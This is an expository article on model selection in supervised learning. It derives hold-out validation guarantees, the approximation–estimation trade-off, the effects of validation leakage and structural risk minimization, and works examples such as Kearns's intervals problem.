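# Choosing among hypothesis classes with held-out data, and what the choice costs in excess risk

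## The problem of choosing a hypothesis class from data

In supervised learning, a learner uses labelled examples to produce a rule for labelling new ones. It chooses the rule from a set, such as all straight lines that divide a plane or all decision trees of a given depth. A small set may contain no good rule, while a large set probably contains one, but a limited number of examples may not be enough to find it. The right size depends on the unknown process that generates the data, so the learner must use the data to choose the size as well. Statisticians call this model selection. It arises whenever someone picks the degree of a polynomial or the number of hidden units in a neural network.

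### Risk and what a sample reveals about it

An example consists of an input x and a label y. The theory assumes that the examples are independent and that they and all future examples come from the same fixed, unknown distribution. A predictor h is a function from inputs to labels, and a loss function measures how bad each of its mistakes is. Some mistakes can be worse than others. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, considers a fire alarm for which a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm 2,000. Most theory of two-label classification uses the simpler 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

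The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example. Under 0-1 loss, it is the probability that h errs. We can't compute R(h) without knowing the distribution, but we can compute R_n(h), the average loss of h on n examples. If the learner fitted h to those examples, R_n(h) is the training error.

Suppose first that someone fixes h before seeing the n examples. The losses then behave like independent flips of a coin with unknown bias, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading average. For losses between 0 and 1 and any ε > 0,

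P( |R_n(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.043. So if a predictor errs on 20% of 1,000 fresh examples, its risk lies between about 15.7% and 24.3%, with 95% confidence.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Suppose there are 100 predictors, again fixed in advance. The chance that any of the 100 averages strays by more than ε from its expected value is at most 5% if the chance for each one is at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005. Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.0005 gives ε = 0.064, compared with 0.043 for a single predictor.

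Neither calculation applies to the training error of a predictor that the learner picked because it did well on those same examples. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by giving each candidate one trial shot. If enough poor archers shoot, one of them will probably hit the bullseye.

### Fitting within one class

A hypothesis class H_k is a set of predictors from which a learner chooses, where k indexes the classes if there are several. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) outputs ĥ_k, the predictor in H_k with the lowest training error. Most interesting classes are infinite, and a union bound over infinitely many predictors gives no useful bound. But even an infinite class can produce only finitely many different strings of labels on n given inputs, so a bound can count those strings instead of the predictors.

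The number of labelings that H_k can produce on n points depends on its VC dimension d_k (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) contains a short proof of the classical result that a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d labelings of n points, for n ≥ d. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, this limit is about 10^243, compared with about 10^3010 conceivable labelings, and only the logarithm of the count enters the error bound. A union bound over labelings gives a deviation of order √((d/n) ln(n/d)) between training error and risk. A finer argument called chaining, which treats similar predictors together, removes the ln(n/d) factor.

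Once training error and risk differ by at most ε for every predictor in the class, ERM is safe. The risk of ĥ_k is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than that of the best predictor in the class, which is at most that predictor's risk plus ε. The total loss is 2ε. The result, with probability at least 1 − δ and a universal constant C, is

R(ĥ_k) ≤ inf R(h) over H_k + C √( (d_k + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

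The ERM predictor is worse than the best predictor in its class by an amount of order √(d/n). Quadrupling the sample size n halves this amount, and quadrupling the VC dimension d doubles it. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) restates a lower bound of the same order that holds for every learner, even one that may output predictors from outside the class.

That lower bound is for the worst case, and a smaller excess risk is possible when the smallest risk in the class, L, is close to zero. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) constructs a learner whose excess over L is of order √(L(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n, which is optimal at every value of L. For ERM, the first term can be larger by a factor of up to √ln(1/L). When L is above a positive constant, this factor is bounded by a constant, and √(d/n) is the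 right rate for ERM.

Bounds of this kind show how the error scales with d and n, but they are close to useless for predicting the error on a particular sample. The sample size that *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* gives for ERM corresponds to an excess risk of 256 √((d + ln(2/δ))/n). For d = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this exceeds 25, although excess risk cannot exceed 1. An older bound of Vapnik's, used in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997), keeps the logarithm but has a small constant. For the same numbers it limits the gap between training error and risk to 0.50, and a coin flip already achieves a risk of 0.50.

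### Approximation error and estimation error

Excess risk is risk minus that of some benchmark. Let R_opt be the risk of the best possible predictor, from any class or none. Measured against it, the excess risk of ĥ_k splits in two:

R(ĥ_k) − R_opt = [ R(ĥ_k) − inf R(h) over H_k ] + [ inf R(h) over H_k − R_opt ].

The first bracket is the estimation error, the price of having only n examples with which to search the class. The second is the approximation error, the price of having confined the search to H_k at all. The infimum that appears in both is the class-level error. (Some writers, among them Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, leave R_opt out of the approximation error. It is the same for all classes, so comparisons between classes come out the same.)

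A larger class has a smaller approximation error and usually a larger estimation error. The learner can bound the estimation error before seeing any data, because the bound of order √(d/n) holds for every distribution. But the approximation error depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner cannot calculate it in advance.

### The intervals problem

Kearns, in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, introduced an example in which both errors are easy to follow. Inputs are uniform on [0,1]. The class H_d contains the step functions with at most d segments, whose labels alternate between positive and negative. Its VC dimension is d, because any labeling of d points needs at most d segments, while alternating labels on d + 1 points need d + 1. The target function, which generates the labels, has s segments of equal width 1/s. It lies in H_s, so R_opt is zero when the labels have no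 noise.

The approximation error is (1/2)(1 − d/s) when d is below s and s − d is even, and zero when d is at least s. A predictor that gives one interior segment of the target the label of its two neighbours has two fewer segments than the target and errs on a stretch of width 1/s. Getting from s segments down to d takes (s − d)/2 such mergers. If s − d is odd, the predictor also has to merge an end segment into its neighbour, which removes only one segment, so the error is 1/(2s) higher than the formula gives.

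Kearns uses √(d/n) for the estimation error, setting the constant to 1 and dropping the logarithm. With n = 10,000 examples and s = 100 target segments, the two errors are as follows.

| d | Approximation error | Estimation error, taken as √(d/n) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.014 | 0.504 |
| 20 | 0.400 | 0.045 | 0.445 |
| 50 | 0.250 | 0.071 | 0.321 |
| 80 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.189 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
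| 150 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The best d is 100, the complexity s of the target. Up to d = s, the sum is a concave function of d, so its minimum over that range lies at one end. The sum is close to 1/2 at the lower end and equals √(s/n) at d = s, so d = s is best once n is at least 4s, here 400. Using half the right number of segments adds 0.22 to the sum, while using twice the right number adds only 0.04.

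Kearns warns against drawing quantitative conclusions from these approximations, and the third column does overstate the error when labels are noise-free and d ≥ s. The estimation error of ERM is then at most of order (d/n) ln(n/d), which is smaller than the column's value when d/n is small.

The best class need not contain the target, because there may be no class that does. Kearns also considers approximation errors that decay like c/d and never reach zero. Adding √(d/n) and minimizing over d gives d = (4c²n)^(1/3). For c = 1, that is about 34 at n = 10,000 and about 68 at n = 80,000, so the best class depends on the sample size.

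### Why training error cannot choose

The classes in the intervals problem are nested, because every function with at most d segments also has at most d + 1. The minimum training error therefore never rises as d grows. It must reach zero by d = n, since n points on a line form at most n runs of equal labels. At that point H_d can fit any labels, including random ones.

If the labels had no noise, training error would reach zero at d = 100 or a little earlier, and a learner could sensibly choose the smallest class with zero training error. This rule does not work when labels are noisy. Kearns and colleagues drew 2,000 examples from a target with 100 segments and flipped each label with probability 0.2. They ran exact ERM in every class, and because they had made the target, they could also compute every true error. The true error was lowest near d = 100, but the training error kept falling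 until the step function followed nearly every flipped label.

They estimate where that happens by counting the label changes between neighbouring points. Of the roughly 2,000 pairs of neighbours, about 1,900 lie within one target segment. Such a pair has different labels if exactly one of the two is flipped, which has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The other 100 pairs straddle a boundary of the target and have different labels with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. The expected number of label changes is thus about 608 + 68 = 676, so a learner who minimized training error over all the classes would choose a hypothesis with almost seven times as many segments as the target.

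A class that can fit anything does damage even when the data have no noise. Seldin imagines predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The sample has n of the 2n students, and the class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to IDs. Some assignment fits the sample perfectly, but its predictions for students outside the sample are no better than random guesses. Those students make up at least half of the total, so its expected risk is at least 1/4.

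An obvious fix is to add a complexity penalty to the training error, but it is hard to know how large the penalty should be. In the experiment with 2,000 examples, the gap between training error and true error grew roughly like √(d/n) well below d = 100 and linearly in d/n well above it. Near 100, where the choice is made, Kearns and colleagues found no simple form. When they compared two well-known penalty rules on the intervals problem, each beat the other at some sample sizes. Multiplying a penalty by a constant improved the results at some sample sizes but worsened them at others.

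A predictor with zero training error can still predict well, as deep neural networks often do. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss this as benign interpolation, and bounds based on VC dimension do not explain it. Benign interpolation makes training error even less helpful for choosing among classes, because we cannot use training error to rank classes that all reach zero, however much their risks differ.

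### The benchmark

Suppose we have trained one predictor ĥ_k in each of K classes. If we knew their risks, we would choose the predictor with the lowest risk, and with it the class it came from. That lowest risk, min R(ĥ_k) over k = 1, …, K, is the natural benchmark for model selection. Kearns and colleagues point out that no rule that must pick one of the trained predictors can achieve a lower risk. The selection cost of a rule is the amount by which the risk of its pick exceeds this minimum.

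The lowest class-level error would be a poor substitute, because in nested classes the largest class always attains it, whatever the sample size. The benchmark takes estimation error into account, and so it moves with n and even with the particular sample. It also comes with a guarantee. Applying the ERM bound to each class with failure probability δ/K, and then the union bound, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

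min R(ĥ_k) ≤ min { inf R(h) over H_k + C √( (d_k + ln(K/δ)) / n ) },

where both outer minima run over the K classes. A learner who matched the benchmark would thus get the best available compromise between approximation and estimation error without ever knowing the approximation errors. What stands in the way is that the risks R(ĥ_k) are unknown and the training errors are biased estimates of them, a problem that the learner can solve by keeping some examples, the validation part, out of the fitting.

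## Training on one part of the sample and comparing on the other

The hold-out method sets some examples aside at the start and uses them only to compare the fitted predictors.

### The procedure

1. Fix K hypothesis classes H_1, …, H_K.
2. Divide the n examples at random into a training part of n_t examples and a validation part of n_v examples, with n_t + n_v = n.
3. Run ERM in each class on the training part. The results are K candidates ĥ_1, …, ĥ_K.
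4. Compute the validation error R_v(ĥ_k) of each candidate, which is its average loss on the validation part.
5. Output the candidate with the lowest validation error, and call its index k̂. Any rule will do for breaking ties.

Step 5 is also empirical risk minimization, this time over a class with K members. In the lecture notes *CSC 665*, Zhang (2019) calls the output "the ERM over the ERMs". *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates the method with polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 10 fitted to the same points. Degree 10 has the lowest training error, but the method selects degree 3 because it has the lowest validation error.

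They also warn that a learner who tries only degrees 1, 10 and 20 in step 1 will end up with a poor model on such data, even if the comparison picks the best of the three. The selection cost does not reflect this, because it is measured relative to the best candidate on the list.

In theory the random division in step 2 is unnecessary, since the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Seldin recommends it because real data are often sorted, for example alphabetically, and the two parts could then differ systematically. But when the order carries information, as with product reviews sorted by date, it can make sense to train on the earlier examples and validate on the later ones.

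### The guarantee and its proof

For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ĥ_k̂) ≤ min R(ĥ_k) + 2 √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n_v) ),

where the minimum runs over the K candidates. The second term on the right is a bound on the selection cost.

The proof starts by conditioning on the training part, that is, by treating it as known. ERM has then already produced K particular functions, and nothing about them is random any more. The validation examples are independent of the training part, so knowing the training part does not change their distribution. They are still n_v independent draws from the distribution that generates future examples. Each R_v(ĥ_k) is therefore an average of n_v independent losses with mean R(ĥ_k), and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each candidate:

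P( |R_v(ĥ_k) − R(ĥ_k)| ≥ ε, given the training part ) ≤ 2 exp(−2n_v ε²).

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the K validation errors differs from its true risk by ε or more is at most 2K exp(−2n_v ε²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n_v)).

Now suppose that all K validation errors are within ε of the corresponding risks, and let k* be the index of the candidate with the lowest risk. Then

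R(ĥ_k̂) ≤ R_v(ĥ_k̂) + ε, because the winner's validation error is within ε of its risk,

R_v(ĥ_k̂) + ε ≤ R_v(ĥ_k*) + ε, because no candidate has a lower validation error than the winner,

R_v(ĥ_k*) + ε ≤ R(ĥ_k*) + 2ε, because the best candidate's validation error is also within ε of its risk.

The chain fails with probability at most δ for every possible training part, so it fails with probability at most δ overall, which completes the proof.

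This proof uses the same argument that bounded the excess risk of ERM in a single class, with K predictors in place of an infinite class. The new step is conditioning on the training part. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that the candidates are not fixed ahead of time, because they depend on the training examples, but the proof only needs them to be independent of the validation examples. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) conditions on the training part in the same way, but then applies Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance of the losses into account, instead of Hoeffding's.

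With n_v = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.041 for K = 20, so the bound on the excess risk added by selection is about 0.082. For K = 2,000 the bound is about 0.106, only 30% higher with a hundred times as many candidates. The bound does not depend on the VC dimensions of the classes.

The proof can be tightened at no cost. Its first inequality has to cover all K candidates, since any of them might win. But the last one concerns only ĥ_k*, which is a fixed predictor once the training part is known, so it needs no union bound. If each of the two inequalities gets half of δ, the cost bound becomes

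√( ln(2K/δ) / (2n_v) ) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n_v) ),

which is 0.071 for K = 20 and 0.083 for K = 2,000. *Model Selection*, a set of slides for a textbook on the mathematics of learning algorithms, proves its version of the guarantee with the same economy. (Zhang's version has no K in the logarithm at all. That must be a slip, because a long enough list of bad predictors will usually contain one that beats a good predictor on the validation part by luck.)

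On average, the selected candidate's risk exceeds that of the best candidate by even less. For a sample split in half, *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a bound of √(ln K / n) on this average excess. In terms of the validation size n_v, the bound is √(ln K / (2n_v)), which also holds for other splits. With n_v = 2,000, it is 0.027 for K = 20 and 0.044 for K = 2,000.

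### Candidates from any source

The proof does not use the fact that the candidates came from ERM. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) notes that validation bounds in general do not involve the training procedure or the hypothesis class. So the candidates can be neural networks for which no useful VC bound exists, or programs that somebody guessed.

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model 100 labelled examples of an unknown rule, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime, and had it write up to five Python programs that might compute the labels. They then ran the programs on 100 other examples and kept the one with the fewest errors. When the model was OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking with access to tools, the chosen programs labelled every test example correctly in 10 of the 13 tasks.

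Their guarantee has the same form as the one above, with 4K in place of 2K, because half of δ covers the chance that the model proposes no good program. For K = 5, n_v = 100 and δ = 0.05, it bounds the excess risk from selection by 0.35. This is far too pessimistic for these tasks, because Hoeffding's inequality covers even the noisiest case, a predictor that errs half the time, whereas a program that computes the rule exactly has zero validation error on every sample.

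In one of the other three tasks, the label was the parity of a number computed with the cryptographic function SHA-256, and the chosen program was right 50.1% of the time. Presumably none of the five programs was better than guessing, so choosing among them added almost no excess risk, even though the learner had learned nothing.

### What goes wrong when validation examples leak

The proof uses the independence of the two parts only once, to claim that the validation losses of ĥ_k still have mean R(ĥ_k) given the training part. Seldin suggests checking this claim by imagining that one validation example is exchanged for a fresh draw from the same distribution. If the candidates would all stay the same, the validation example is as good as a future one for estimating their risk. If the learner also trained on that example, the exchange might change the candidates, and the claim fails.

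A small case shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that inputs are real numbers, no two of them equal, and that each label is positive with probability 0.8 whatever the input. There are two classes:

- The first class contains only the two constant predictors. With a reasonable amount of data, ERM picks "always positive", which has risk 0.20.
- The second class contains all functions. One of its empirical risk minimizers is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On a fresh input it errs when two independent labels differ, so its risk is about 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

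With 2,000 clean validation examples, the constant predictor almost certainly has the lower validation error. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 2,000 are also in the training part. Each leaked input is its own nearest training example, so the nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors on the leaked half. It makes about 320 errors on the clean half, for a validation error of 0.16. The constant predictor errs on about 400 of the 2,000, or 0.20. Selecting the predictor with the lower validation error therefore means choosing the nearest-neighbour rule, which raises the risk by 0.12, although the theorem would bound this increase by 0.066 for K = 2.

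The proof fails where it applies Hoeffding's inequality. Given the training part, the nearest-neighbour rule's loss on a leaked example is always 0, but the proof requires it to be 1 with probability 0.32. As long as more than 37.5% of the validation part has leaked, enlarging it only makes the wrong choice more likely.

Leakage can change the ranking of the candidates because it lowers some validation errors more than others. It hardly affects the constant predictor, which cannot memorize anything, and it lowers the error most for classes that can fit any labels, whose training errors were already misleading.

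A learner may compare the candidates on the training part itself, which *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) calls "a more extreme and direct form of overtuning". Overtuning means choosing settings that suit the comparison data better than they suit future data. Training data can also end up in the comparison part by accident, for instance when a data set contains the same photograph twice and the copies land in different parts.

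Independence can also fail when the training and validation parts share no examples. A learner might look at the validation errors, design new candidates in response and compare them on the same validation part. The new candidates depend on the validation examples, so conditioning on the training part no longer fixes them. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 8*, therefore asks learners to choose all the candidates, using the training data however they like, before evaluating any of them.

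### Adding the estimation error

So far the guarantee compares the winner with the best of the K candidates. To see what that candidate achieves, we can add the ERM bound from the previous section, now with n_t examples. It has to hold in only one class, the one that minimizes class-level error plus estimation error. Which class that is depends on the distribution and on n_t but not on the examples drawn, so this step needs no union bound over classes. Allowing each half of the argument to fail with probability δ/2 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

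R(ĥ_k̂) ≤ min { inf R(h) over H_k + C √( (d_k + ln(2/δ)) / n_t ) } + 2 √( ln(4K/δ) / (2n_v) ),

where the outer minimum runs over the K classes. The first term is the guarantee for a learner who knew the best class in advance and had n_t examples. The second is the price of not knowing it. The learner also pays for training on n_t examples when n were available. With an even split, that multiplies an estimation error of order √(d/n) by √2 (the best size for the split is a separate question).

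In the intervals problem with 100 target segments and n = 10,000, suppose the learner trains on 8,000 examples, validates on 2,000 and considers the K = 20 values d = 20, 40, …, 400. By Kearns's approximation, the best candidate has d = 100 and a risk of √(100/8,000) = 0.112. Selection adds at most 0.027 in expectation, so the selected hypothesis has an expected risk of at most about 0.139. Training on all 10,000 examples would give a risk of 0.100 if the learner knew the right d, and 0.200 if it avoided the choice by using the largest class.

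In this example, choosing a class is better than using the largest one, even though the choice uses a fifth of the data. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* derives general conditions under which the error bounds for selection are tighter than those for ERM over the whole space. It also quotes a specialist in penalty methods who found it "a bit disappointing" that a method as crude as hold-out works so well.

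### When the choice costs more than the training

The constants in the two error terms are not comparable. The one in the ERM bound is again far too pessimistic (it is 32 in *Model Selection*), while the one in the selection term is much more realistic. It is more informative to drop both and compare √(d/n_t) with √(ln K / n_v). The two are equal when

d = (n_t / n_v) ln K.

For n_t = 8,000 and n_v = 2,000, this gives the following break-even points.

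| Candidates K | √(ln K / n_v) | VC dimension d with equal √(d/n_t) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.039 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 0.062 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.083 | 55 |

If the best class has a VC dimension well above the number in the last column, selection adds less excess risk than estimation. For d = 100, the list would need about 70 billion candidates for the two to be equal. This is why Zhang concludes that class complexity dominates when the two parts of the sample are of similar size, and why Krishnamurthy calls the excess risk from validation "usually negligible" compared with the candidates' own errors.

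*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over the settings of learning algorithms that compared candidates using hold-out or cross-validation, which repeats the split and averages the results. Overtuning was usually mild, but in about 10% of cases it led to a configuration with a higher true error than the default or the first one tried.

For a fixed K and a fixed proportion of validation data, the selection term falls like 1/√n. If the best class has a fixed VC dimension and its estimation error is of order √(d/n), that error also falls like 1/√n, so selection does not change the rate at which excess risk falls. If the best class grows with the sample, the selection term becomes a smaller share of the excess risk. With approximation errors of 1/d, for example, the smallest sum of approximation and estimation error falls like n^(−1/3). Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000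 examples divides that sum by about 4.6 and the selection term by 10.

Selection can be harder than training when the list of classes is extremely long. Suppose there are 1,000 input variables and the learner wants a linear classifier that uses only 10 of them. Every subset of 10 variables defines a class of VC dimension 11, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 subsets, far too many to train a candidate for each. With the same split as before, the training term √(d/n_t) is 0.037 and the selection term √(ln K / n_v) is 0.16.

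The excess risk from choosing among classes can also dominate when the list is short, if the best class is very small. A class of VC dimension 1, such as the rules that label a number positive when it exceeds some threshold, has √(d/n_t) = 0.011. Choosing among 20 classes adds 0.039 on the same scale.

The gap is wider when the best class learns fast. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) shows that in any class of finite VC dimension, ERM learns at least as fast as ln(n)/n when predictors in the class can bring the risk down to zero. In a noise-free intervals problem with two segments, (d/n_t) ln(n_t/d) is about 0.002, roughly a twentieth of the selection term for K = 20. Adding a selection term of order 1/√n to an error of order ln(n)/n gives a bound of order 1/√n.

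That slow rate comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is not always inherent in the hold-out method. In *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi study a variant that adds a small penalty to later candidates, which allows the list to be infinite. They remark that Bernstein's inequality can remove the square roots from their bound. *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) proves a bound without the square roots for trees that estimate the ratio of two probability densities. The selected tree's excess risk over the best possible function is at most 5/3 of the best candidate's, plus a term of order ln(K) ln(n_v)/n_v, ignoring a factor for the range of the predictions. If the number of candidates is fixed and the validation part is of the same order as the training part, that term is of no larger order than the trees' own estimation error, so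 selection does not change their convergence rate.

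## How the cost grows with the number of candidates

The bound on the excess risk from choosing among K candidates grows like √(ln K). This growth is slow but unlimited, so the bound gives no guarantee for an infinite list, such as one with a polynomial of every degree. Choosing the candidate with the lowest validation error can fail on an infinite list. Suppose that the first candidate errs on 10% of inputs, and that each later one labels inputs by its own coin flips, made in advance. Each later candidate has a 2^(−100) chance of making no errors on 100 validation examples. The infinite list almost surely contains one that makes none, and its risk is 1/2.

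### Weights over the classes

The union bound requires only that the failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so they need not be equal. Before seeing the validation part, the learner can give class k a weight w_k, with all the weights summing to at most 1, and let the validation error of ĥ_k mislead with probability w_k δ. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate on the list satisfies

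R(ĥ_k) ≤ R_v(ĥ_k) + √( (ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n_v) ).

The margin of error for class k includes a term ln(1/w_k) that is absent for a single candidate fixed in advance. With K equal weights, this term is ln K. On an infinite list, the weights have to shrink towards zero, so the margin widens along the list. The learner therefore has to add to the validation error a penalty that grows with k.

Bartlett and colleagues use the penalty √(ln k / n_v), which corresponds to weights proportional to 1/k². Their learner outputs the candidate ĥ_k̂ with the lowest score

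S_k = R_v(ĥ_k) + √(ln k / n_v).

The search always ends, because the learner can stop once the penalty alone exceeds the best score so far. With 100 validation examples and a best score of 0.3, no candidate after number 8,103 can improve on that score.

### The guarantee and its proof

Applied to a validation part, their Theorem 1 makes two claims. For every ε > 0,

P( R(ĥ_k̂) > S_k̂ + ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2n_v ε²),

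and on average over samples

E R(ĥ_k̂) ≤ min { E R(ĥ_k) + √(ln k / n_v) } + 1/√(2n_v),

where the minimum runs over all k = 1, 2, ….

To prove the first claim, suppose that the chosen candidate's risk exceeds its score by more than ε. Then at least one candidate on the list has this property, so the probability is at most the sum over all k of

P( R(ĥ_k) − R_v(ĥ_k) > ε + √(ln k / n_v) ) ≤ exp( −2n_v (ε + √(ln k / n_v))² ) ≤ exp(−2n_v ε²) / k².

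The first inequality is Hoeffding's, conditional on the training part. The second comes from expanding the square and dropping the nonnegative cross term. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, which is less than 2, so the claim follows.

For the average, let Y_k = R(ĥ_k) − R_v(ĥ_k) be the amount by which validation flatters candidate k. The chosen candidate's risk exceeds its score by Y_k̂ − √(ln k̂ / n_v). That is at most the sum, over all k, of the positive part of Y_k − √(ln k / n_v), and the terms of this sum are small:

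- For k = 1 there is no penalty. Y_1 has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n_v), so its positive part averages at most 0.25/√n_v.
- For k ≥ 2, integrating Hoeffding's bound shows that the average is at most 1/(4k² √(n_v ln k)). These terms add up to less than 0.2/√n_v.

So on average the risk of the chosen candidate exceeds its score by less than 0.45/√n_v, which is below 1/√(2n_v). (Bartlett and colleagues integrate the first claim instead. Integrating it exactly gives a constant about 1.3 times theirs, but the sum over classes shows their result is correct.) The chosen candidate has the lowest score, so its expected score is at most E S_k for any fixed k. Validation errors are unbiased, so E S_k = E R(ĥ_k) + √(ln k / n_v), which completes the proof.

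Their Corollary 1 restates the bound in terms of overfitting. ERM does at least as well on the training part as any fixed predictor in the class, and the expected training error of a fixed predictor is its risk. The expected training error of ĥ_k is therefore at most the class-level error of H_k, and so

E R(ĥ_k) ≤ inf R(h) over H_k + E[ risk of ĥ_k − training error of ĥ_k ].

The learner thus gets nearly the best balance between approximation error and actual overfitting, without needing a formula for the overfitting or any VC dimensions.

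### What a place on the list costs

With n_v = 2,000, the penalty is 0.034 for k = 10 and 0.059 for k = 1,000, so moving a class from 10th to 1,000th place raises its penalty by a factor of only √3. The term 1/√(2n_v) adds 0.016 in both cases. Candidate 1,000 has to make about 50 fewer errors than candidate 10 on the 2,000 validation examples to be chosen over it.

Other weights give the classes different margins. The following table gives √(ln(1/w_k) / (2n_v)), the part of the margin that depends on the weight, for n_v = 2,000.

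| Weights | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 for each of 1,000 classes | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 6/(π²k²) | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| 2^(−k) | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.416 |

No choice of weights keeps the cost low for every class, because among any K classes at least one has weight 1/K or less, and its cost is at least that of a finite list of K. With weights of order 1/k², the cost of a late class is about √2 times the cost on a finite list that ends with it. If the weight instead halves at every step, the cost of late classes is much higher. The 1,000th class then needs an advantage of about 0.4 over the first, which rules it out in most problems.

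The learner can use prior knowledge to order the list. For example, if it expects low-degree polynomials to do well, it can put them first. This is valid as long as it fixes the order before looking at the validation part.

### Structural risk minimization

Theorem 1 does not require a validation part. It holds for any estimate of the risk of ĥ_k that is unlikely to be much too low, including one computed from the training examples. One such estimate is the training error plus a bound on how far training error can fall below risk anywhere in H_k. With weights on the classes, this gives structural risk minimization (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974. The learner uses all n examples for training and outputs the predictor h that minimizes

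R_n(h) + C √( (d_k + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where H_k is the class containing h that has the smallest penalty. The weights do the same work as before: the uniform bound for class k may fail with probability w_k δ. The penalty now also contains the VC dimension d_k, because the learner has used the same examples to search the class.

*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives the guarantee for SRM by the same steps as for ERM, with penalized training error in place of training error. SRM achieves the lowest available sum of class-level error and penalty, up to a factor of 2 on the penalty.

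For nested classes with d_k = k, the weights hardly matter. With w_k of order 1/k², ln(1/w_k) is about 9 for k = 100, compared with a VC dimension of 100. The difficulty with SRM is the rest of the penalty, which has to cover the worst distribution. Bartlett and colleagues give a version with explicit constants, in which the score of class k is

training error + √( (d_k ln(2n) + ln 4) / n ) + √( 2 ln k / n ).

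In the intervals problem with 100 target segments, no noise and n = 2,000, class 100 contains the target and has zero training error, but its score is 0.71. The class of constant predictors has a training error of about 0.50 and a score of 0.57, the lowest of any class. SRM therefore outputs a constant predictor, which is no better than guessing.

A learner that trains on 1,600 of these examples and validates on 400 does much better. A function with 100 segments that fits the training part can be wrong only in the 99 gaps between neighbouring training inputs where the label changes. These gaps together cover about 12% of the inputs on average. The function's validation error is therefore at most about 0.12 and its penalty is 0.11, so it easily beats the constant predictor's 0.50. By n = 10,000 the SRM penalty has shrunk enough for SRM to choose class 100 as well.

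### The guarantee depends on the division into classes

The same set of hypotheses can be divided into classes in many ways, and Sterkenburg shows that the division changes the guarantee. Suppose that inputs have two features and the learner considers all quadratic curves that separate positive from negative inputs. It can run ERM on the whole set, or it can make the straight lines a class of their own and run SRM with weight 1/2 on each class. The VC dimensions are 3 for lines and 6 for quadratic curves (Sterkenburg uses 4 and 5, which does not affect the argument). The error terms, without their constant, are:

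- √( (6 + ln(1/δ)) / n ) for ERM on the whole set,
- √( (3 + ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n ) for SRM if a line is best,
- √( (6 + ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n ) for SRM if only a quadratic curve is best.

For δ = 0.05, dividing the set makes the error term 14% smaller if a line is best and 4% larger if not. The learner cannot know in advance which case holds.

The possible gain from SRM increases with the number of classes. Sterkenburg considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions 1 to 100 and equal weights. If the best hypothesis first appears in class 25, the SRM term is a little over half the ERM term for the whole set. If it first appears in class 100, the SRM term is only 2% larger. The SRM term is smaller whenever d_k + ln 100 is below 100, which is true of the first 95 classes. Sterkenburg argues that SRM is sensible even for someone who does not believe that the best hypothesis is simple, because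 the possible gain is large and the possible loss is small.

He also raises the objection that if the ERM bound for the whole set was already too weak to be useful, a slightly worse bound is not useful either. He replies that the learner can see which class SRM chose and how large the penalty was. If SRM chooses a late class, or an early one with a high training error, the learner has reason to go back and choose other classes.

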